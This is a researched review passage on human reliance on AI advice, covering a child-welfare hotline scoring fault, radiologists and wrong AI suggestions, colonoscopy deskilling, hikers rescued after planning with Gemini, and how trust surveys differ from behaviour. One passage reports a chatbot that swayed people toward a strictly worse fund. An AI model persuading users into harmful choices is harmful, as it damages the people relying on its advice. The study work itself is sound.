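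A system that makes mistakes could leave its users better or worse prepared to work without it. Users who catch some errors may keep checking, and so keep practising, while users who miss them may learn the wrong steps. Only GPT Base and the sometimes-wrong Molly made errors before people had to work alone. The restaurant study varied accuracy and explanations separately, as a proper test requires, but its groups were small. In the school, the errors seem to have mattered most while students still had the tool. Taking GPT Base away would probably have immediately improved their scores on the practice problems where it consistently got the logic wrong.

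## Deployed systems and professional users

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or online recruits, who lost little by following bad advice. Professionals could be more careful because they have more training, often have more information, and can harm a patient or a child if they make a mistake.

Evidence about professionals comes mainly from field records and tests on prepared cases. Field records show what people did at work, but other conditions may change at the same time, and often nobody knows what the right decision was. In a test, researchers choose the cases and know the answers, but no patient depends on the result. News reports of single accidents describe real consequences but seldom contain enough detail to explain them.

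### A faulty score at a child-welfare hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave workers at its child-welfare hotline, who decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse to investigate, a scoring tool. The tool used county records to score each case from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be placed outside the home or that someone would call about the child again. If any child's placement score reached 18, the screen labelled the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

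The county later discovered that some of the scores were wrong because database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the inputs. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this error to study how workers respond to wrong scores. They recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the original and the corrected scores. Most of the scores the workers saw had been right or nearly right, but a few had been far off.

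| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| High enough risk for the label, before the tool existed | 58% |
| High enough risk for the label, with the tool | 71% |
| Label on the screen, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| Label on the screen by mistake | 57% |

The tool influenced which calls the workers investigated. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but afterward a larger share of the investigations went to high-risk cases. They still declined to investigate many cases with the label, and declined more often when the label was a mistake.

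Workers also caught many scores that were too low. They investigated about the same share of the cases that should have had the label whatever the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest.

Judged by the recalculated scores, then, the workers could tell right advice from wrong. But they may not have noticed any errors in the scores, because someone who gave more weight to the call than to the score would have made the same decisions.

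The fault did not affect the call itself or the county's records, where workers could look up the family's history. The workers had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who started later would do as well, a concern Bainbridge also raised about later generations of plant operators. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. The researchers suggest that displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records.

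The recalculated score is an imperfect standard for judging the workers. It is only a better estimate of risk than the original score, and a case that should have scored 17 instead of 18 may still have deserved a visit. The researchers also calculated it from records that could have changed since the call, for example if a different person was later identified as the perpetrator. If an investigation added information that raised the score, the original score would look too low and the worker would seem to have spotted an error. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider such changes less important than the fault.

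The outcomes of the investigations support the workers' judgement. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case or offered services for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The study has no outcomes for families who were not investigated, so it cannot show how many children the workers wrongly passed over.

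Professionals may also correct errors more in one direction than the other. The hotline workers showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high, except among the highest scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. For violent offences, the judges were more likely to accept mistakenly lenient recommendations and tended to discount mistakenly harsh ones.

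### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Radiologists did much worse with wrong advice in a test on prepared cases. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to the standard categories that guide further care. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the system a good record, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

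The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the published averages for those 40 mammograms.

| Experience | Readers | Right category, suggestion right | Right category, suggestion wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. Only the very experienced group, which had just five readers, matched this. All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so the very experienced readers' advantage came entirely from cases where it was wrong. Experience seems to have helped the radiologists tell right suggestions from wrong ones, probably because the most experienced could read the images better for themselves. In the comparison of tutors with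 crowd workers, by contrast, the tutors were more reluctant to follow any label, right or wrong.

These figures do not show how much of the drop the advice caused. They compare different mammograms, and those with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read. A radiologist could also reject a wrong suggestion and still choose the wrong category, because there are several. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI system was simulated. The experimenters also chose its error rate of 30%.

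*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller test that avoids the first problem, because its nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI and 23% of the time with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, but the false marks clearly misled the inexperienced group.

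Experience may protect readers less well against errors of omission than against false alarms, which give them a spot to check. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They also spent less time looking at those cancers. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), covering what appears to be the same study, cites an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser noted that experienced readers used good judgement about the AI's false alarms but tended to follow it when it missed something.

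Unlike these radiologists, the hotline workers were good at catching cases that the software had underrated. Real consequences may have made them more careful, but they also had better ways to check the score. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the readers in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment had the mammogram and a heat map that they could switch off. The heat map came from the same supposed AI system as the suggestion, so it could not provide an independent check. RSNA does not mention whether the readers also had patient histories or earlier images. The hotline workers had heard the caller's account regardless of the score, and could read a history that contradicted it.

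### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors perform without an AI system after getting used to it. In the studies of wrong advice, professionals still had the system. During a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The AI marks possible growths on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date.

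The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, on days when the AI was off, a difference of six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

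One possible reason is that the doctors came to rely on the marks and searched less carefully without them. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI. But unlike most of the withdrawal experiments, this study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or not, so any other change between the two periods could also have lowered detection.

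One such change was in the mix of patients. On January 1, 2022, only weeks after the AI arrived, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This gave the centres room for more patients from the waiting list, and the number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged. The researchers could not fully adjust for the reason patients had come, which was unknown for 37% of them.

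Workload is another possible explanation. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that the near doubling of colonoscopies left doctors more tired or with less time. However, the count covers only the patients in the study, and the extra patients took places that screening had left free, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less, or not at all. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. That figure would help show whether they were rushing.

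Detection was also unexpectedly low with the AI on. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier, though this difference could be due to chance. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. Either the doctors had become less careful even with the AI on, or something else, such as the change in patients, lowered detection whether or not the AI was on.

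Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from these figures that if using AI makes doctors perform worse when they work without it, trials comparing work with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit. Zhou replies that one would first have to check whether the doctors who worked without AI in those trials had used it before.

Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost skill. Osmani doubts people with so much experience could lose it in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits. Lower effort is another possible explanation, as it was in the fraction experiments. Harm to patients is also uncertain, since the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before.

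### A Norwegian trial without a decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost it. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, the researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors and what they found | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
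|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced, adenomas | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced, polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced, polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a decline as large as the Polish one is unlikely but a smaller one is possible. AI had not improved these doctors' detection, so they may never have relied on it enough to do worse without it.

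The inexperienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, are closer to the novices in the earlier experiments. They found more polyps with AI, but almost none of the gain remained after adjusting for differences between doctors. On the raw figures they seem to have kept half of it, but two of the seven, both with above-average detection rates from the start, did half of the group's colonoscopies in the last phase and only a quarter in the first.

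The trial cannot rule out that AI slowed their learning. The last phase came on average about 17 months after the first, and trainees would normally have improved with practice by then. The trial had no comparison group of similar trainees who never used AI.

The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors still used the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had lost it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, a system that is only sometimes available could affect unaided performance more than one that has been permanently removed.

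### Faults and outages as natural experiments

The hotline study was possible because a fault produced wrong scores that no researcher could ethically have planted. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that such faults are not uncommon but that organisations rarely disclose them. To learn from a fault, researchers also need a record of what the screen showed and a way to work out what it should have shown. The published cases may therefore come from organisations that keep better records and supervise their staff more closely than most.

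Software can also get worse without breaking down. Clauser warns that radiologists who are used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. Diagnostic Imaging recommends regular local checks of the AI's accuracy, especially after updates. Radiologists would then not have to catch the first errors themselves after a long run of good advice, which theory suggests is especially hard.

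An outage could also serve as a natural experiment on the loss of support. Users do not choose when a service fails, so researchers could compare the same people's work before, during and after the failure, and check whether heavy users suffered more than occasional ones. But an outage of a few hours would mostly measure disruption. People might postpone their hardest tasks or switch to another service, and those who kept working would have to change their routine at once, so their work could suffer even if they had lost no skill.

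### The rescue on Mount Shasta

In 2026, three novice hikers needed rescue from Mount Shasta in California after using Google's chatbot Gemini to plan their climb. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026), they reached the summit at about 7 p.m., although rangers recommend turning back at noon. One injured a knee on the way down, and the group spent the night in a canyon. The sheriff's office said Gemini had advised them to bring far less food and water than they needed.

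*Hikers rescued from California's Mount Shasta* (CBS News, 2026) refers to "incorrect AI information" in its headline, but Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, told Jefferson Public Radio that the information "wasn't terrible" and that the hikers had also made bad decisions.

Neither report includes the hikers' questions or Gemini's full answers, so it is unclear whether Gemini told them when to turn back. Advice on supplies could have been reasonable for the eight-hour ascent they had planned and still have left them short after a night outdoors. It is also unclear what they would have packed without Gemini, since novices can underestimate a mountain on their own.

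This case does not show how common such accidents are. The three incidents involving AI that Meyers had seen that year were his first of this kind, and only this one required a rescue. Rangers do not meet the people who followed a chatbot's advice and came home safely, so estimating the risk would require data on how many hikers planned their trips with a chatbot and how often similar hikers without one got into trouble.

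### Why causes are hard to separate at work

Field records cover conditions that short experiments leave out. Professionals may use a system for months, its errors arise by accident, and people can consult other information before they decide. The hotline study gives some reason to expect fewer harmful errors at work than in the laboratory, at least where staff can check an independent source.

But organisations usually change other things when they introduce a system. When the hotline introduced its new score, it also began requiring workers to get a supervisor's approval to decline the highest-risk cases. Investigations of those cases could therefore have increased because workers trusted the score, because getting approval took effort, or both. In Poland, screening was suspended within weeks of the AI's introduction.

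Better trials could separate some of these causes. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work both with and without AI, in random order. Because the effects of AI may outlast its use, such a trial would need long enough breaks between periods and a comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Recording how long each doctor inspected the bowel would help distinguish lost skill from haste.

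## What users say about their trust

The records from the child-welfare hotline show that workers often went against wrong scores, but not whether they had noticed the errors, which only the workers could have answered. Researchers collect such answers through questionnaires, interviews after the task, and think-aloud studies, in which people describe their thoughts as they work. These methods capture what users believe, or are willing to say they believe. Researchers sometimes treat the answers as a substitute for measuring what users do.

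### What a trust score measures

The simplest questionnaire has one item. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) asked people in experiments about the fat content of meals to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed with the statement "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food." Longer questionnaires combine several ratings. The exit survey in the oil-drilling game, for example, combined ratings of statements about the algorithm's speed and correctness. Combining ratings reduces the influence of one careless answer, but two people can reach the same total for different reasons.

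Scores also depend on what the questionnaire item refers to. In *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, participants rated advisers as less competent when they knew the advisers were AI systems, but the researchers found no evidence that they rated the recommendations worse. People may also be thinking of the company behind the AI when they answer. *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes a retirement investment task in which people's use of AI advice depended on how trustworthy and expert they thought the firm providing it was. So a user could give "this AI" a low score while thinking well of its advice and its maker.

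Researchers cannot detect overreliance from a trust score alone, because overreliance means following a recommendation that is wrong. They also need to know which recommendations were wrong and whether the user followed each one. For example, two cooks could both rate their trust in the kitchen software 4 out of 5, even though one follows all 15 of its wrong recommendations and the other checks them against a cookbook and rejects all 15.

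Researchers also can't tell whether a trust rating of 4 out of 5 is too high for software that is right 85% of the time, because the rating scale has no fixed relation to accuracy. They can avoid this problem by asking users how many recommendations out of 100 they expect to be right. This measures calibration, but users' estimates may not match their behaviour. The students in the simulated cockpit underestimated how often the aid was right, yet followed most of its wrong instructions. A researcher who saw only their estimates would have concluded that they trusted the aid too little.

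Trust scores can also rise when the system has not improved. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted the same biased model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias. Confidence ratings have a similar weakness. In the film experiments, people with access to a chatbot were much surer of their answers but were right much less often.

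### Two explanations of the fat on a plate

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether designers can use ratings to predict which of two explanations will help people more. They also tested a common shortcut called the proxy task, in which people predict the AI's answer instead of making a decision with its help. People who can predict the AI's answers presumably understand it, and researchers often hope that this understanding will carry over to real decisions.

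In the proxy task, 183 people looked at 24 plates of food. For each plate, a simulated AI decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients, and the participants had to predict its decision. The researchers told them the true percentage, so they didn't need to know anything about nutrition. But they had to study the explanation, because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the plates. In one case it mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

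Each participant saw one kind of explanation for half of the plates and another kind for the other half. One kind showed four other plates that the AI had identified as similar, and the participant had to work out what they had in common with the new one. The other kind listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised.

In a second experiment, people saw the same plates and made the decision themselves, with the AI's recommendation and one of the two explanations beside each plate. Comparison groups had either no AI or recommendations without explanations.

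| | Predicting the AI's decision | Deciding with the AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that people trusted more | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
| Explanation that people preferred | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
| Explanation with which people recognised the AI's errors better | – | Similar plates |

The preference reversed when the task changed, so ratings from the proxy task would have misled a designer about which explanation people would like in use. Ratings from the real task would have been a worse guide to safety, because people trusted the ingredient list more but recognised the AI's errors better with the similar plates.

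Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the proxy task makes people pay attention to the AI, whereas people making a decision can choose how much attention to give it and tend to avoid mental effort. An ingredient list is quick to read and seems to settle the matter. Comparing a plate with four others takes more effort, but that effort may help people notice the error. If so, people will often give the highest ratings to the display that lets them do the least checking.

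This comparison shows that trust ratings can mislead, which makes them unsafe as the only test of a design. It covered only two explanations in one task, so it cannot show that they usually do. The restaurant study's finding that people preferred subgoal-based explanations also calls for caution, because everyone who stated that preference had watched only correct actions.

### Preferring a human and following the AI

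People's stated preferences between advisers may also differ from how much each adviser influences them. Researchers at City St George's, University of London, studied this with investment decisions and published the work in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. According to Ракурс's *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, a Ukrainian news report, most of the more than 1,250 participants said they would rather have advice from a human. They then made investments with real money at stake, were randomly given advice from a human or an AI, and could change their decisions. Both kinds of advice influenced them about equally.

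*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) describes what appear to be the first two of these experiments, which Constanza Musso ran with Andreas Kappes. The first had 138 participants and 32 rounds of investment, and the second had 578 participants and 26 rounds. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), with 50 meaning indifference.

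In the first experiment, the average preference was 56.8 and the average weight of advice was 0.43, which means that people moved, on average, a little less than halfway from their first investment to the recommended one. The weight did not differ significantly between human and AI advice in either experiment.

An average of 56.8 is close to indifference, so a large gap between the influence of human and AI advice would have been surprising. People with a strong preference did take more of the advice from the adviser they preferred, whether human or AI. Musso (2024), a conference abstract about the same 716 people, concludes that preference and the use of advice are independent. That conclusion is too strong, because a real effect of preference can nearly disappear from the average. To take invented numbers, suppose 80 people in 100 give either adviser a weight of 0.43, while 12 strongly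 prefer humans and eight strongly prefer AI. If these 20 people give their preferred adviser a weight of 0.55 and the other 0.31, the average weights for human and AI advice will differ by only 0.01.

Participants also compared a human and an AI adviser in the abstract, but in the game they received advice from only one and could not choose which. Someone who would have picked a human therefore had only the AI's figure to use. Musso found that people's stated intention to take the advice predicted their use of it better than their preference between advisers did.

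Preferences also vary by topic. In *Me vs. the machine*, 283 people rated their preference on the same kind of scale for each of ten topics, and the average was 62.9. They preferred humans most strongly for dating and relationships, and slightly preferred AI for technology and software.

### Where the source of advice does matter

Other research, however, finds that people follow advice more when a human is involved in giving it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separated people who only judged advice from people who had to decide whether to follow it, and reports a strong "human superiority effect" among those who had to decide. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment, bank customers followed investment advice more when a human adviser had worked on it with an AI than when it came from the AI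 alone. The researchers attribute this largely to the emotional appeal of having a human involved.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade had significantly less effect. The chatbot was just as influential when people believed that a bank had provided it and knew that the bank had an interest in their choice.

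The format of the advice may explain some of the disagreement. In the City St George's game, an adviser needed only to supply an amount, so a language model had little chance to use its skill at arguing. Greubel and colleagues' chatbot could hold a conversation, and so could the language model that outperformed human advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiments. The bank's customers were deciding in a setting where they might expect to deal with a person.

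In the experiment with the two funds, one fund was strictly better, so Greubel and colleagues could see that people made a mistake by following the chatbot. An average weight of advice can't show this, because moving 43% of the way towards a recommendation is sensible if the recommendation is good and harmful if it is bad.

Attitudes can still help to explain behaviour when researchers measure both. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes a study in which people tried to tell photographs of real faces from synthetic ones, with guidance from either an AI or humans. People with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling the faces apart, but only when the guidance came from AI. If they were just worse at judging faces, they should have done worse with human guidance too.

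### Clinicians thinking aloud

In *Explainable recommendations and calibrated trust*, Naiseh, Cemiloglu and colleagues (2021) investigated why explanations fail to help, which counts of accepted and rejected recommendations do not show. They watched 16 medical professionals who often used clinical decision support. The participants said what they were thinking as they worked through scenarios with several designs of explained recommendations.

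Naiseh and colleagues describe two errors of trust calibration, over-trust and under-trust. They define both by what people do, so the terms mean the same as overreliance and underreliance. They trace these errors to participants skipping explanations or misapplying them to the task.

A doctor who skips the explanation may miss a mistake it could have revealed, or reject good advice that the explanation would have convinced them to accept. Misapplying an explanation can be harder to notice, because the doctor has read it and may feel better informed. For example, a system might recommend a drug and show three similar patients who recovered after taking it. A doctor might take this as evidence that the drug works for such patients, but the system has shown only which records it matched.

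Shortening an explanation might get more people to read it but not help those who misinterpret it. A fuller explanation might prevent misinterpretation, but more people might skip it. A designer could not tell which change to try from a log of accepted recommendations alone.

The study had 16 participants, which is enough to identify kinds of error but too few to estimate how common they are. Thinking aloud probably also changes how people work. Buçinca and colleagues concluded from their own think-aloud study that the method may make people put more mental effort into a decision than they normally would. If so, clinicians on a busy ward may skip even more explanations than the clinicians in the study did. Novices may misapply more explanations because they know less about what a good reason looks like.

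In *Clinical decision support*, YangLu describes a later experiment by Naiseh's group that used ratings. Medical professionals confirmed or rejected prescriptions with the help of recommendations that were sometimes incorrect. The researchers compared four kinds of explanation with no explanation and recorded whether participants' reported trust rose or fell.

Trust ratings are much more useful when researchers separate those for correct recommendations from those for incorrect ones, because they can then see whether an explanation helps users tell the two apart or only makes the system more persuasive. But a doctor who doubts a recommended prescription may still confirm it for lack of a better idea, so researchers would also need to look at users' decisions to measure overreliance.

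### When to ask and when to watch

Asking users is the only practical way to learn some things about a failure. If a cook follows a wrong recommendation, the log looks the same whether they missed the error, suspected it but had no alternative, or were in too much of a hurry to care. The log also doesn't record what they blamed. In Nourani and colleagues' insect study, trust ratings alone would not have explained why some people still distrusted the classifier after it improved.

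Self-reports also help predict whether people will adopt a system, because those who refuse to open it leave no behaviour to measure. A preference that made little difference in the investment game could matter a great deal when bank customers choose between an app and an appointment. Even then, researchers should ask about a specific intention. Ракурс notes that young people dislike AI more than older people do but also use it more, so general dislike poorly predicts who will use it.

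Researchers have to measure overreliance, discrimination and learning from behaviour, because users cannot report an error they missed, and people who have learned less with a recommender may not realise it. The students who used GPT Base, for example, did not realise they had learned less.

Researchers who combine both methods have to be careful about when they ask their questions. Asking after every step whether the recommendation made sense would prompt people to check it, much as cognitive forcing does, and could make a system look safer than it is. A single question at the end may give too much weight to recent events. In Buçinca and colleagues' proxy task, the AI was wrong on plates 22 and 23 of 24, just before people rated their trust for the second time. The researchers had varied the order of the explanations, so the late errors did not affect one kind more than the other. If a study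 took only one rating, at the end, two late errors could make a system seem much less trusted than it had been for most of the session.
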